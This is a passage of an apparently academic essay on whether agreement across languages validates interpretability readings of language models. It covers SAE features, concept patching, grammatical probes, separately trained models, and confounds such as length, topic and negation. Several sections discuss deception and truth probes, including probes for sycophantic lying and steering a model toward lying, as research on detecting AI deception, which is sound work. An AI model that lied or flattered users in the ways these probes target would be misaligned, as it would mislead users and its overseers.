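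The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is evidence that shared content matters, but it doesn't show which part matters. The unrelated sentences differ in topic, in the people and places they mention, and in what they assert. Features for any of these could produce the gap.

Karne's other result, the rate at which individual features with content labels miss the same content in another form, depends on the layer.

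| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16 the script makes no clear difference. By layer 53, features miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although they have become more reliable in English. Karne attributes the difference to the amount of training text. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large web crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for about 0.2%. Most Serbian on the web is in Latin script. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but Karne did not vary the training text to test it.

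The same result therefore has different weight as evidence in different languages. Suppose that a correct feature fires on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence 65% of the time, roughly the rate at layer 53, and that a wrong one still fires 30% of the time. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, compared with 3 in a language where the correct feature fires 90% of the time. A miss should halve the odds that the feature is correct, whereas in the other language it would divide them by 7. The 65% is only a stand-in for the true rate, because nobody knows which of Karne's labels are correct. Karne also points out that when a feature fails to fire, a more general one may fire in its place, so the model may still represent the content.

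Hits in English and Russian provide no evidence for the label here, because Karne used them to choose the features. The same is true whenever researchers search thousands of features for ones that agree across languages and then cite that agreement as support for the label.

### Moving a concept between languages

Overlap doesn't show that a model uses what its languages share. Dumas and colleagues used patching to test whether it does, comparing two hypotheses. The model might represent a concept separately from the language that expresses it, or it might have one representation of "book" and another of "Buch", each usable only for translation between particular languages.

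To distinguish between the hypotheses, they averaged activations from five prompts, each translating the word for BOOK between a different pair of languages, such as German to Italian or Dutch to Finnish. They took each activation at the last token of the word to be translated. They then replaced the activation at the French word in their French-to-Chinese "lemon" prompt with this average, from a chosen layer onwards. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a useless mixture. Instead, the model wrote the Chinese for "book" when the patch began at any layer up to 15, and gave it a higher probability than when the patch came from a single pair of languages.

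Averaging over several prompts in one pair of languages produced no such gain, so the gain came from the variety of languages. The result held in six other models, including Llama 2 70B. The model could also define the concept from an averaged activation, and these definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when it was given the word itself.

Averaging keeps the concept part $u_c$ and shrinks the language part and the remainder. The experiment shows that the concept part is enough for the model to name a book in Chinese. It doesn't show that the remainder is empty or unused. Neither hypothesis covers a model that has a shared core for each concept and also stores what is particular to each language's word. The experiments used simple concepts, many of them things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study concepts specific to one language,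 such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They used 398 nouns with human translations, averaged activations over up to 42 language pairs, and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the whole expected word. They also followed one model, EuroLLM-1.7B, through 26 stages of training. For most language pairs, translation from the averaged activation was at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even early in training.

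Native speakers then examined the answers, which had not been done in earlier patching studies. Some of the apparent improvement had little to do with better concepts. The French word "avocat" means both a lawyer and an avocado. In ordinary translation the model could answer "avocado" when the word list expected "attorney", and with the patch it answered "attorney". The averaged activation came from other languages, so the ambiguity of the French word had largely disappeared before the model had to translate anything. Without the patch, the model also copied the French "tour" into English, but with it the model wrote "tower". For the Spanish "mañana", the patch changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow", and both are correct translations.

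Some of the gain from averaging across languages may come from discarding meanings that only one of the languages combines in a word. This weakens Dumas and colleagues' inference that the gain comes from noise cancelling out and leaving a cleaner concept. The basic finding still holds, because the model produces the right concept even in a language that was not included in the average. Its errors were more often related words, such as more general terms, than unrelated ones. But the method worked worst for rare words. With French and Spanish input, patching caused more errors on the least frequent nouns than ordinary translation did.

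Patches can also succeed by carrying something other than a concept. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) inserts activations from English multiple-choice questions into runs on the same questions in other languages. A control patch could also change the answer, so the English activations may carry the symbol of the chosen option as well as the meaning. The study therefore measures how many more answers change with the matching English question than with the control.

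### Grammatical features

Grammar allows a test in which the correct answers in each language don't come from translation. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sentences in 23 languages that linguists had annotated for properties such as number, tense and gender. They trained a separate probe for each property in each language on middle-layer activations from Llama-3-8B. They then estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced each probe and kept the 32 most influential features.

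For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

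Agreement between languages should mean that a reading is correct in each language. This is the same as staying constant under translation only if the concept itself stays constant, and grammatical gender often doesn't. The word for "table" is feminine in French ("la table") and masculine in German ("der Tisch"), so a feature for feminine gender that is correct in both languages has to fire on the French word but not on its German translation.

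The removal experiment is limited because Brinkmann and colleagues chose features for their influence on the probes and then tested removal on the same probes, so some drop was inevitable. The informative result is that probes trained separately in different languages relied on the same few features.

It is less certain whether the model also relies on these features. In a further test, Brinkmann and colleagues fixed a single feature at an artificial value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely disturbed other properties. However, some properties required changing more than one feature, and the strength of the intervention had to suit each property and language. Some interventions produced nonsense. They also noticed that some features strongly affected a probe but had less effect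 on the text the model wrote.

### Do shared parameters force agreement?

All these results come from testing several languages in one model, which uses the same parameters for all of them. If the model handles Finnish by first converting it into something close to English, a test in Finnish partly repeats the test in English. A probe that depended on the English word "secret" could then also pass in Finnish. This worry is realistic, since earlier work cited by Dumas and colleagues converted middle-layer activations directly into words and found English ones, even when the task involved other languages.

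Shared parameters don't guarantee agreement, however. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small models on two artificial languages that had no tokens in common. Both languages described arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 112, where counting past 112 returns to 0. After training on addition alone, the models were nearly perfect in both languages, and the answers in the two languages varied along almost the same eight directions, with an overlap of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for separately trained models. Yet the same number had unrelated activations in the two languages, with an average cosine of 0.015. When the researchers read an answer in one language through the output tokens of the other, it was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

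Addition doesn't determine which number is which. If $a + b = c$, then $ka + kb = kc$ for any multiplier $k$, so replacing every number $x$ with $kx$ keeps every sum correct. Including relabellings that also add a constant, 12,656 relabellings preserve addition on these numbers. The model therefore can't learn from the sums which word in one language matches which word in the other.

Training on more operations removed some of this freedom. Subtraction fixes zero, because $a - a = 0$ under every permitted relabelling. Models trained on both addition and subtraction aligned zero across the languages, with a cosine of 0.79, but not the other numbers. Training on addition and on choosing the larger of two numbers leaves only one labelling, and the average cosine rose to 0.84.

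The same pattern appeared when Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier in one language and tested it in the other. With addition and subtraction, a classifier that detected sums equal to 0 was 81% accurate in the new language. One that detected sums equal to 1 was 52% accurate, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

In these models, agreement came from relations that both languages described, and sharing parameters was not enough to produce it. This supports the agreement argument by tying agreement to content. Each concept also needs its own test, because a model can represent one number similarly in two languages and a neighbouring number quite differently. The experiment excluded the names, digits and borrowed words that real languages share, so it can't show how much of the agreement in a large model comes from relations.

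### Models trained separately

The most direct way to remove shared parameters is to compare models that share none. Goldfish is a family of small language models, each trained on a single language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them, for languages including English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each model had its own vocabulary and training text.

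The average CKA between models was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences to break the pairing, so chance explains little of the similarity. The score was higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German) than for distant ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), and it rose with the amount of training text. To check that the result did not depend on the Goldfish design, Zhou and colleagues compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups and found averages of 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

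CKA ignores rotation, so the researchers next looked for a rotation that would map one model's activations onto another's. They fitted it on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

They then tested whether the second model could use a rotated activation:

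1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and save the activations at "France".
2. Rotate them with the mapping already fitted on whole sentences.
3. Run the German model on the German version of the prompt for a different country, and replace the activations at that country's name with the rotated ones.
4. Check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than before.

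This succeeded for 66% to 85% of country pairs across five target languages. Patching within one model succeeded for 76% to 98%, and random activations with the same statistics succeeded for about half. Results from English to German were more mixed for other kinds of fact.

| Fact | Same model | Rotated from English | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| Country and continent | 88% | 53% | 5% |
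| Landmark and city | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work and composer | 75% | 79% | 64% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the German model's prediction, but their score counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, even if the model still prefers the old one. The random column also shows that chance isn't always 50%. The difference for composers is based on only 56 pairs and could be an accident. The effect is clear for capitals, countries and continents, and remarkably, a mapping fitted on whole sentences works on single words inside factual prompts.

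The rotation is essential, since unrotated English activations did worse than random ones for capitals. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* also uses Goldfish models, and reports that patches steer predictions in sensible directions without any learned mapping. The result for capitals is evidence against this being true in general, and there is no obvious reason why separately trained networks would use the same axes for the same things.

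A rotation can't move one concept without moving all the others, so it can't hide differences between languages by adjusting concepts one at a time. Such differences would appear in what is left over after rotation. Even at the layer where matching worked best, this remainder was between 0.79 and 0.93 times as large as the target activations. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is mostly harmless because it lies largely in directions along which the target model's activations vary little. But Holmström and colleagues found that such directions were enough to identify a text's language almost perfectly, so some of what is particular to each language's concepts could be there too.

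### How much translated training text matters

Agreement between languages might also arise because a multilingual model's training text contains sentences next to their translations. Training on this text rewards the model for treating a sentence and its translation alike, so the agreement would partly reflect translators' choices.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested whether training on translated pairs helps models learn shared representations of English and Finnish, which are unrelated languages. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with translated pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. By the end of training, the four models were about equally aligned. A measure of correlation between the activations for translated sentences peaked at about 0.7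 in every model. The pairs seemed to speed up alignment early in training and slightly reduced the number of neurons that responded to only one language.

Even the 0% model read text from the translated collection, because Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's text from it to keep the subject matter similar. The 0% model apparently read these sentences without seeing them beside their translations. The experiment therefore shows that *pairing* makes little difference, at least up to 5% of the text. It doesn't show what would happen if a model never read both versions of anything. Leino and Tiedemann add that their ordinary web text may contain hidden translations as well. Their correlation measure is also unaffected by linear transformations, so equal scores don't mean that an English probe would work equally well in Finnish in all four models.

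Körner and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about translated text. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, its developers switched from translations paired mainly with English to translations aligned across many languages. Accuracy improved, especially for languages with less training text. But the developers raised the share of books, encyclopedia articles and other high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the improvement may have little to do with the translations.

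### The dependence that remains

Agreement between separately trained models can't be a by-product of shared parameters. The tests still aren't independent, though, because the languages have other things in common.

The training texts describe the same world and often the same events, and some are translations of each other. Zhou and colleagues checked the Goldfish training text for foreign languages and found at most 0.1% English in the text for the eight other main languages, but that check can't detect a French article translated from English. Languages also share conventions that have little to do with meaning, such as the full stop, which two models can learn independently. In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) planned to compare SAE features between Goldfish models and expected the features common to all languages to include ones for punctuation and numerals.

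The test material is a more serious problem. Researchers usually write or collect one set of examples and translate it, so every language has the same people, places, numbers and arrangement of examples. If the lies in the English set all come from role-plays, as in Nyoma's study of deception, so do the lies in the Russian and Chinese sets. Results from five translations of one flawed test are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five, however different the languages are and however the models were trained. Examples written from scratch by speakers of each language would come closer to Perrin's independent methods.

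Suppose that $s = 0.5$ in the earlier formula, made up of a 0.2 probability that a wrong reading passes everywhere because one model handles all the languages alike and a 0.3 probability that it passes because of a cue in the test texts. Repeating the tests on separately trained models would at best remove the 0.2, raising the ceiling on the likelihood ratio from 2 to 3.3. The ceiling would stay there for as long as the researchers kept translating the same examples.

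## First objection: shallow features also survive translation

If the lies in an English test set are longer than the honest answers, the lies in its Finnish translation will be longer too. A probe that detects only this shallow feature will do equally well in both languages.

The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A reading can score well by tracking any property that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
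2. Some shallow features of a text remain after translation.
3. Models represent some of these features in the same way in different languages.
4. So a reading that tracks only a shallow feature can be invariant across languages.

Few researchers would dispute the first premise, since Garg found that a text-only classifier nearly matched published probes for age and education. The objection also needs both the second premise, which is about texts, and the third, which is about models. In a Finnish translation, the lies may still be longer than the honest answers, but if the model represented length along unrelated directions in the two languages, an English length probe would fail in Finnish and the test would expose it.

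### What survives in the text

*Written form* includes names, digits, loanwords and punctuation. A Spanish translation of a news report keeps "Microsoft", "2019" and most of the commas. How much survives depends on the languages. Japanese, for example, usually spells foreign names in its own script.

*Structure* includes the length of a text, the position of a word in it and the parts of speech. Languages differ in all of these, but a structural feature can still pass a test that ranks examples if translation preserves their order. For example, if sentences of 10 and 20 words become Finnish sentences of 7 and 14 words, a length probe still ranks them correctly.

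*Correlated content* is any part of the texts' meaning that happens to accompany the concept, such as their topic, their emotional tone or the situation they describe. The role-play in Nyoma's deception prompts is an example.

Correlated content is the most serious problem of the three. A researcher can remove most of the shared written form by choosing a language with a different script, and weaken the shared structure by choosing one with a very different grammar, but no choice of language removes the topic. An accurate translation has to keep a mention of money or the anxious tone of a plea, so better translations preserve this kind of shallow feature more reliably.

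### A money detector in five languages

Suppose a researcher collects 100 deceptive statements that all mention money ("The refund is already in your account") and 100 honest statements that don't ("The museum opens at nine"), then has them translated into Spanish, Finnish, Korean and Swahili. A probe that detects only whether a statement mentions money, and labels those that do as deceptive, would classify all 200 correctly in all five languages.

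Now the researcher adds 100 honest statements about money and 100 deceptive ones about other things, and has them translated as well. The probe gets every new statement wrong.

| | About money | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 original, all correct | 100 new, all wrong |
| Honest | 100 new, all wrong | 100 original, all correct |

Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in all five languages. The new English statements alone would have been enough to expose the problem, which would have stayed hidden however many more languages the original 200 were translated into.

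The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If a fraction $q$ of the deceptive statements and a fraction $r$ of the honest ones mention money, and there are equally many of each, the money detector's accuracy is

$$\frac{q + (1-r)}{2}$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $r = 0.1$, the accuracy is 85%. Translation changes neither fraction, so the accuracy is the same in every language. A researcher might mistake this steady, imperfect score for a real but noisy deception signal.

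A probe can also track both deception and topic. Suppose it adds $a$ to a statement's score for deception and $b$ for money, where both are positive. On the original 200 statements, its AUC is 1 for any such $a$ and $b$. On the balanced set, its AUC is still 1 if $a$ is larger than $b$. If $b$ is larger, the probe ranks honest statements about money above deceptive statements about anything else, and the AUC drops to 0.75. A middling score on balanced data can therefore come from a probe that does detect deception but gives more weight to the topic.

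### What models represent alike across languages

Evidence for the third premise comes from *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022), a study of XLM-R, an early multilingual model that fills in missing words. Chang, Tu and Bergen pooled activations from 88 languages and looked for the directions that best separated tokens by their position in the text. Along these directions they could tell roughly where a token stood without knowing its language. This is not very surprising, because XLM-R receives the same position signal as part of its input in every language. But it matters for probes because they usually read the final token, whose position is the length of the text.

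Their result for parts of speech is stronger, because nobody gives the model that information. Nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate clusters along shared directions, whichever language they came from. Chang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and studied only one model, so they established that such directions exist but not how closely the languages agree. They also counted 945 tokens that occur regularly in at least 90% of the 88 languages. Most are punctuation marks, numbers and strings of one or two Latin letters. A model starts from the same list of numbers for such a token in every language, so it doesn't have to learn that the written form is shared.

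Negation is another feature that models share across languages. Nguyen and colleagues derived a negation direction from English sentences, and it also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. In Gemma-3-4B, it added or removed negation in 94% to 100% of translations from these languages into English. Dishonest answers may well contain more denials, such as "I did not open the file", than honest ones. If they do, a probe for negation could pass as a deception probe in all of these languages.

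A direction meant to represent something else can also pick up written conventions. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of translated words to estimate directions for the differences between eight European languages. The directions involving German overlapped with directions for capitalisation, probably because German capitalises every noun. These directions represent languages rather than concepts such as deception, and capitalisation can't carry over to Chinese or Arabic. But a probe for names that transfers between languages written in the Latin alphabet could easily be detecting capitals.

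A case from fake-news detection suggests that a classifier can prefer a shallow feature even when a better one is available. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a version of XLM-R on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model did very well on held-out articles from the same collection. Haroon then tested it on 13,388 articles from another Urdu collection, half of them real, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of them fake.

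The two collections also differ in subject matter, with more politics in one and more sport and film in the other, so length may not be the whole explanation. But a classifier that had learned "long means fake" would behave this way. If Haroon had translated the first collection into other languages and tested the classifier on the translations, the difference in length would have remained and the classifier might have seemed to work.

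### Truth probes and the word "not"

Even a truth probe can track correlated content. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But the AUC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 when the probes were tested on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

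An AUC of 0 means that the probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly but gets them the wrong way round, which is very different from chance. The following table shows how this can happen.

| Statement | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |

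Let $m$ be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, and let $n$ be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The truth of the statement is then $t = m \times n$. In the training data $n$ is always +1, so $t = m$ and a probe trained on that data could be tracking either. In the negated statements $t = -m$, so a probe that tracks $m$ gets all of them wrong.

The early probes seem to track whether the city and the country belong together, which is content. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement contains "not". That can't be quite right, because a detector for "not" would be at chance on the affirmative statements, none of which contains the word.

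The model does compute truth in later layers. At layer 7, the direction that follows $m$ accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction that follows $t$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about a third, and in the middle layers the $t$ direction accounts for the larger share. From those layers on, probes trained on affirmative statements also work on negated ones.

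The same reversal can happen without negation. Garg discusses published work in which researchers trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested them on statements that one number is smaller. A classifier given only the text got 0% of the new statements right. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 7% right, so it was apparently tracking which number came first, as the text-only classifier was. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version got 55%, which is close to chance.

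Both shortcuts should survive translation. Paris and France are associated in every language, and a translator has no reason to change the order of two numbers. But nobody seems to have tested the failure on negated statements layer by layer in a language other than English, and all of Poulis and colleagues' examples are in English. The closest evidence is from *Truth is Universal* (2024), which reports that a pair of directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation, also accounts for statements in German, though that analysis used a single layer of each model.

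The missing experiment would be easy to run because the statements Poulis and colleagues used, about 1,600 affirmative and as many negated, are all short and formulaic. If a probe from layer 7 transferred to French and Chinese, it would have an AUC near 1 on affirmative statements in all three languages and near 0 on negated ones. Anyone who tested only the affirmative statements would mistakenly report a universal truth direction. The probe might also not transfer at all, since models usually share less between languages in their early layers. Translation would then expose the mistake.

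### A transfer result that length might explain

These problems can make a good score in a second language hard to interpret. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that a given passage doesn't support. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Probes trained on English or Hindi had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99 in Hinglish, and Singh concludes that the truthfulness signal survives language mixing.

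The labels leave room for another explanation. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. The measure was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer counted as a hallucination if its $F_1$ score was below 0.5. Suppose the reference has three words, and a model gives a correct twelve-word answer that includes all three. Then $P = 0.25$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.4$, so the answer counts as a hallucination. Singh asked the models for short answers, which should reduce the problem, but if any wordy answers remained, length would help predict the hallucination label in every language.

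The probes trained on Hindi were also tested on nearly the same questions, because Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some of the words in the Hindi ones with English words. One of these probes had an AUC of 0.94 at layer 2 of the model Mistral, before the model had written any of its answer. At that point, a probe can detect little beyond the type of question. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers were faithful, so the probes also had very few faithful examples to learn from.

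Singh doesn't report how well length or question type would predict the labels, so it is hard to say how much of the score comes from them. The probes may still detect hallucination, but we would expect good transfer to Hinglish under either explanation, so good transfer isn't evidence for one over the other.

### The reply that spelling explains little

Defenders of translation tests can reply that shallow similarity can be measured and is small. Mathewson made the most extensive measurements, using NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, and 101 basic concepts, such as NIGHT, WATER and DOG, in 135 languages. The concepts come from the Swadesh list, which linguists use because languages rarely borrow words for its concepts. For each concept, Mathewson averaged the cosine between its activations in every pair of languages, after correcting for anisotropy. This *convergence* averaged 0.58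 and ranged from 0.12 for LOUSE to 0.91 for NIGHT.

If similar spelling produced the convergence, concepts whose words look alike in many languages should converge more. Among the 92 languages with Latin script, spelling similarity explained 1.2% of the differences in convergence between concepts, and similarity in sound explained almost none.

Mathewson also compared distances between activations after subtracting the average for each language. For pairs of languages with different scripts, different concepts were on average 2.6 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. Shuffling the concept labels within each language gives a ratio of about 1. Shared spelling can't explain this result, because the words being compared have no letters in common.

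The 1.2% figure, however, is how much of the variation in convergence between concepts on the list is explained by differences in spelling. It is not how much spelling contributes to the similarity between translations. The list was designed to exclude the words that look most alike, and its average spelling similarity is only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because spelling is a weak cue for nearly every concept on the list, it can't explain much of the difference between them.

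Loanwords, which are spelled more alike across languages, had a higher average cosine before the correction. For 60 modern words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet", spelling similarity was 0.26, twice that of the Swadesh list, and the average cosine was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the list. For ordinary nouns such as "hammer" and "basket", whose spelling is no more alike than that of the Swadesh words, the cosine was 0.78. Test sets for truth and deception are often full of the names of cities, companies and famous people, which are more like loanwords such as "internet" than Swadesh words such as "night".

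Tokenization and sentence context also affected convergence. Core nouns from the Swadesh list converged more than other concrete nouns, but the difference disappeared once Mathewson accounted for how many tokens the model splits each word into (an average of 1.7 for the core nouns and 2.2 for the others). When Mathewson placed each foreign word in the same English frame, "I saw a … near the river", average convergence rose from 0.45 for words on their own to 0.58.

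The study answers the part of the objection about written form, at least for basic vocabulary in one translation model, but it provides much less evidence about correlated content. The category of a concept, such as people, animals or body parts, explained 25% of the differences in convergence. A model that recorded only the category would still pass the test with shuffled labels, because the words for DOG would be closer to each other than to the words for NIGHT. It would fail only on comparisons within a category, such as DOG with FISH.

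### What each control rules out

Researchers use several controls to exclude shallow features, and they exclude different things.

| Control | What a pass rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated partner sentence of similar length | Length, and features that all sentences share | Any content of the sentence, including its topic |
| Shuffled translation pairs | Features that the whole collection shares | Anything particular to a pair, such as a name or a question mark |
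| Changed script | Shared letters and tokens | Structure and all content |
| Paraphrase | Particular words and phrases | Topic, tone and usually names |
| Same-topic contrast pairs | Everything the two members of a pair have in common | Anything else that differs between them |
| Patching or steering | Features that have no effect on the output | Another feature that the same activation or direction contains |

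A control that uses an *unrelated partner*, as in Karne's comparison, can show that features track some of a sentence's content, but not which concept they track. A money feature would fire on "The refund is already in your account" and on its Russian translation, but not on an unrelated Russian sentence about the weather. It would therefore pass this control even if it were labeled "deception".

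Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Linear Concepts* how much it can matter to compare real translation pairs with shuffled ones. They grouped activations into clusters and measured how much an English sentence and its Mandarin translation overlapped in the way their tokens were distributed over the clusters. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap averaged 0.244 for real translations and 0.201 for shuffled pairs, so more than 80% of it didn't depend on the sentences having the same meaning. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, the overlap was 0.141 for real translations and 0.140 for shuffled pairs.

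The score left after subtracting the shuffled score isn't all meaning either. Specht and colleagues suggest that punctuation and sentence structure may contribute to it. The translation of an English question is also a question, whereas a shuffled partner usually isn't.

Changing the script, as Karne did with Serbian, is a narrower test than translation because it changes only the letters of a sentence. A feature that detects only money could work in both alphabets, so passing this test doesn't show that a feature represents anything deeper.

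Paraphrasing does more, since it changes words and often their order within one language. But a good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it has the same weakness as a good translation. Combining the two, as Karne did, protects better against features of wording but not at all against correlated content.

*Same-topic contrast pairs* are the only control in the table that deals with topic directly. Each pair has a positive and a negative example that are as alike as possible. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs for sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Both examples in a pair have the same science question and user biography, and they differ only in the answer the user prefers and the answer the model gives.

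Ying and colleagues trained each probe on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts or logical inferences, and the probes worked well on other kinds. But on the sycophantic lies their average AUC was about 0.55, barely above chance. The model could still have a general representation of lying. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a suitable direction exists, but training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. The original probes looked more general than they were because they transferred well between five kinds of truth, and transfer between five languages might mislead in the same way.

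Contrast pairs control only for the features they hold constant. Nguyen and colleagues took their negation direction from sentence pairs that are matched about as closely as possible, but the negative sentence is still one word longer, as in "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight".

Interventions help with this because a researcher can check what changes in the output and what doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues counted a steered translation as a success only if negation was added or removed as intended and the rest of the content stayed the same. A direction for length or topic would fail that test, and random directions almost always did. Nyoma's equivalent test for deception adds the direction during honest answers, which should make the model lie about the same subject. If the model starts talking about money instead, the direction has been mislabeled.

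Even then, some uncertainty about the label remains. In each of three models, Nguyen and colleagues found a single SAE feature that controlled negation in several languages. Gemma's feature fires mainly on the negating word, Llama's on other words in a negated context, and Qwen's on both. All three pass the same intervention test and would get the label "negation".

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, although the direction separated true from false very well. The model may represent truth in general without using that representation to choose its answers.

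The text-only classifiers that Garg recommends for work in one language need adapting for a second. A classifier trained only on English letter sequences will fail in Korean regardless of what the probe detects, so outperforming it there proves nothing about the probe. A fair comparison would train the classifier on translated examples in the second language, or give it features that apply in both languages, such as text length and topic.

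The most direct way to remove correlated content is to balance the test set, as in the money example, but the number of groups needed grows quickly. With $k$ suspected features, each either present or absent, covering every combination for both deceptive and honest statements takes $2^{k+1}$ groups, which is 4 for one feature and 64 for five. Balancing also can't control for a feature that nobody has thought of.

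Using different examples in each language offers some protection against those. Suppose the English lies are about money and the Korean lies, which Korean speakers wrote from scratch, are about health, while the honest statements in both languages are about other things. A money detector would classify every English statement correctly, but it would label every Korean statement honest and be right half the time. The researcher would then discover that the detector doesn't track lying, even without having suspected money.

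## Second objection: translation equivalents may express different concepts

A translation test can also reject a correct reading. If two languages divide up a subject differently, an accurate reading should differ between them, and the test will count that difference as an error.

The Russian word "ruka", which means both hand and arm, can cause this problem. "U menya bolit ruka" can mean "my hand hurts" or "my arm hurts", and an English translator has to choose. A correct feature for hands will fire on the first translation but not the second, so its response to the Russian sentence will differ from its response to one of them. List, Forkel and colleagues (2022) note in *Lexibank, a public repository of standardized wordlists* that many of the world's languages use one word for both.

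The objection requires only that common translation pairs differ often enough, in the subjects researchers care about, to change the correct reading. Speakers of different languages could still have comparable minds. Linguists and psychologists have tried to measure how often such pairs differ.

### Colours and anger

Suppose we have nine paint samples, three green, three light blue and three dark blue. English speakers have two basic words for them, "green" and "blue". Russian speakers have three, because they call light blue "goluboy" and dark blue "siny". Vietnamese speakers can call all nine "xanh", adding another word when the difference matters. The nine samples make 36 pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether the two samples have the same basic name.

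| Languages compared | Pairs on which they agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English and Russian | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| English and Vietnamese | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| Russian and Vietnamese | 9 of 36 | 25% |

A reading that matched each language's colour words exactly would get these scores, but one that sorted the samples the same way in all three languages would be wrong for at least two of the languages.

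However, the differences between languages have limits. Stevenson and Merlo (2022), in *Beyond the Benchmarks*, describe colour vocabularies as a trade-off between making fine distinctions and using few words, and add that people find some colour groupings much more natural than others. Languages therefore use only a small fraction of the possible divisions.

Emotions are harder to compare because nobody can lay out samples of them. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Joshua Jackson and colleagues instead looked for colexification, where one word covers two or more emotions, in 2,474 spoken languages. They treated two emotions as closely related in a language family if many of its languages used the same word for both. They then built a network of 24 emotion concepts for each family and compared the networks.

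The networks differed significantly, and geographically closer families had more similar ones. "Anger", for instance, was linked to "envy" in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Hawaiian. Suppose a language has one word for both anger and envy, and a speaker uses it to describe a woman whose sister has just won a prize. An English translator would probably write "envy". A feature for anger might fire on the original but not on the translation, and both responses could be correct.

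All the families separated emotions mainly by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and by how much they arouse the body. *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's summary of the study, attributes this pattern to both cultural and biological evolution. The two dimensions are coarse, though. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and arousing, so a reading could agree on these dimensions across every language without distinguishing anger from fear.

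### How closely everyday words match

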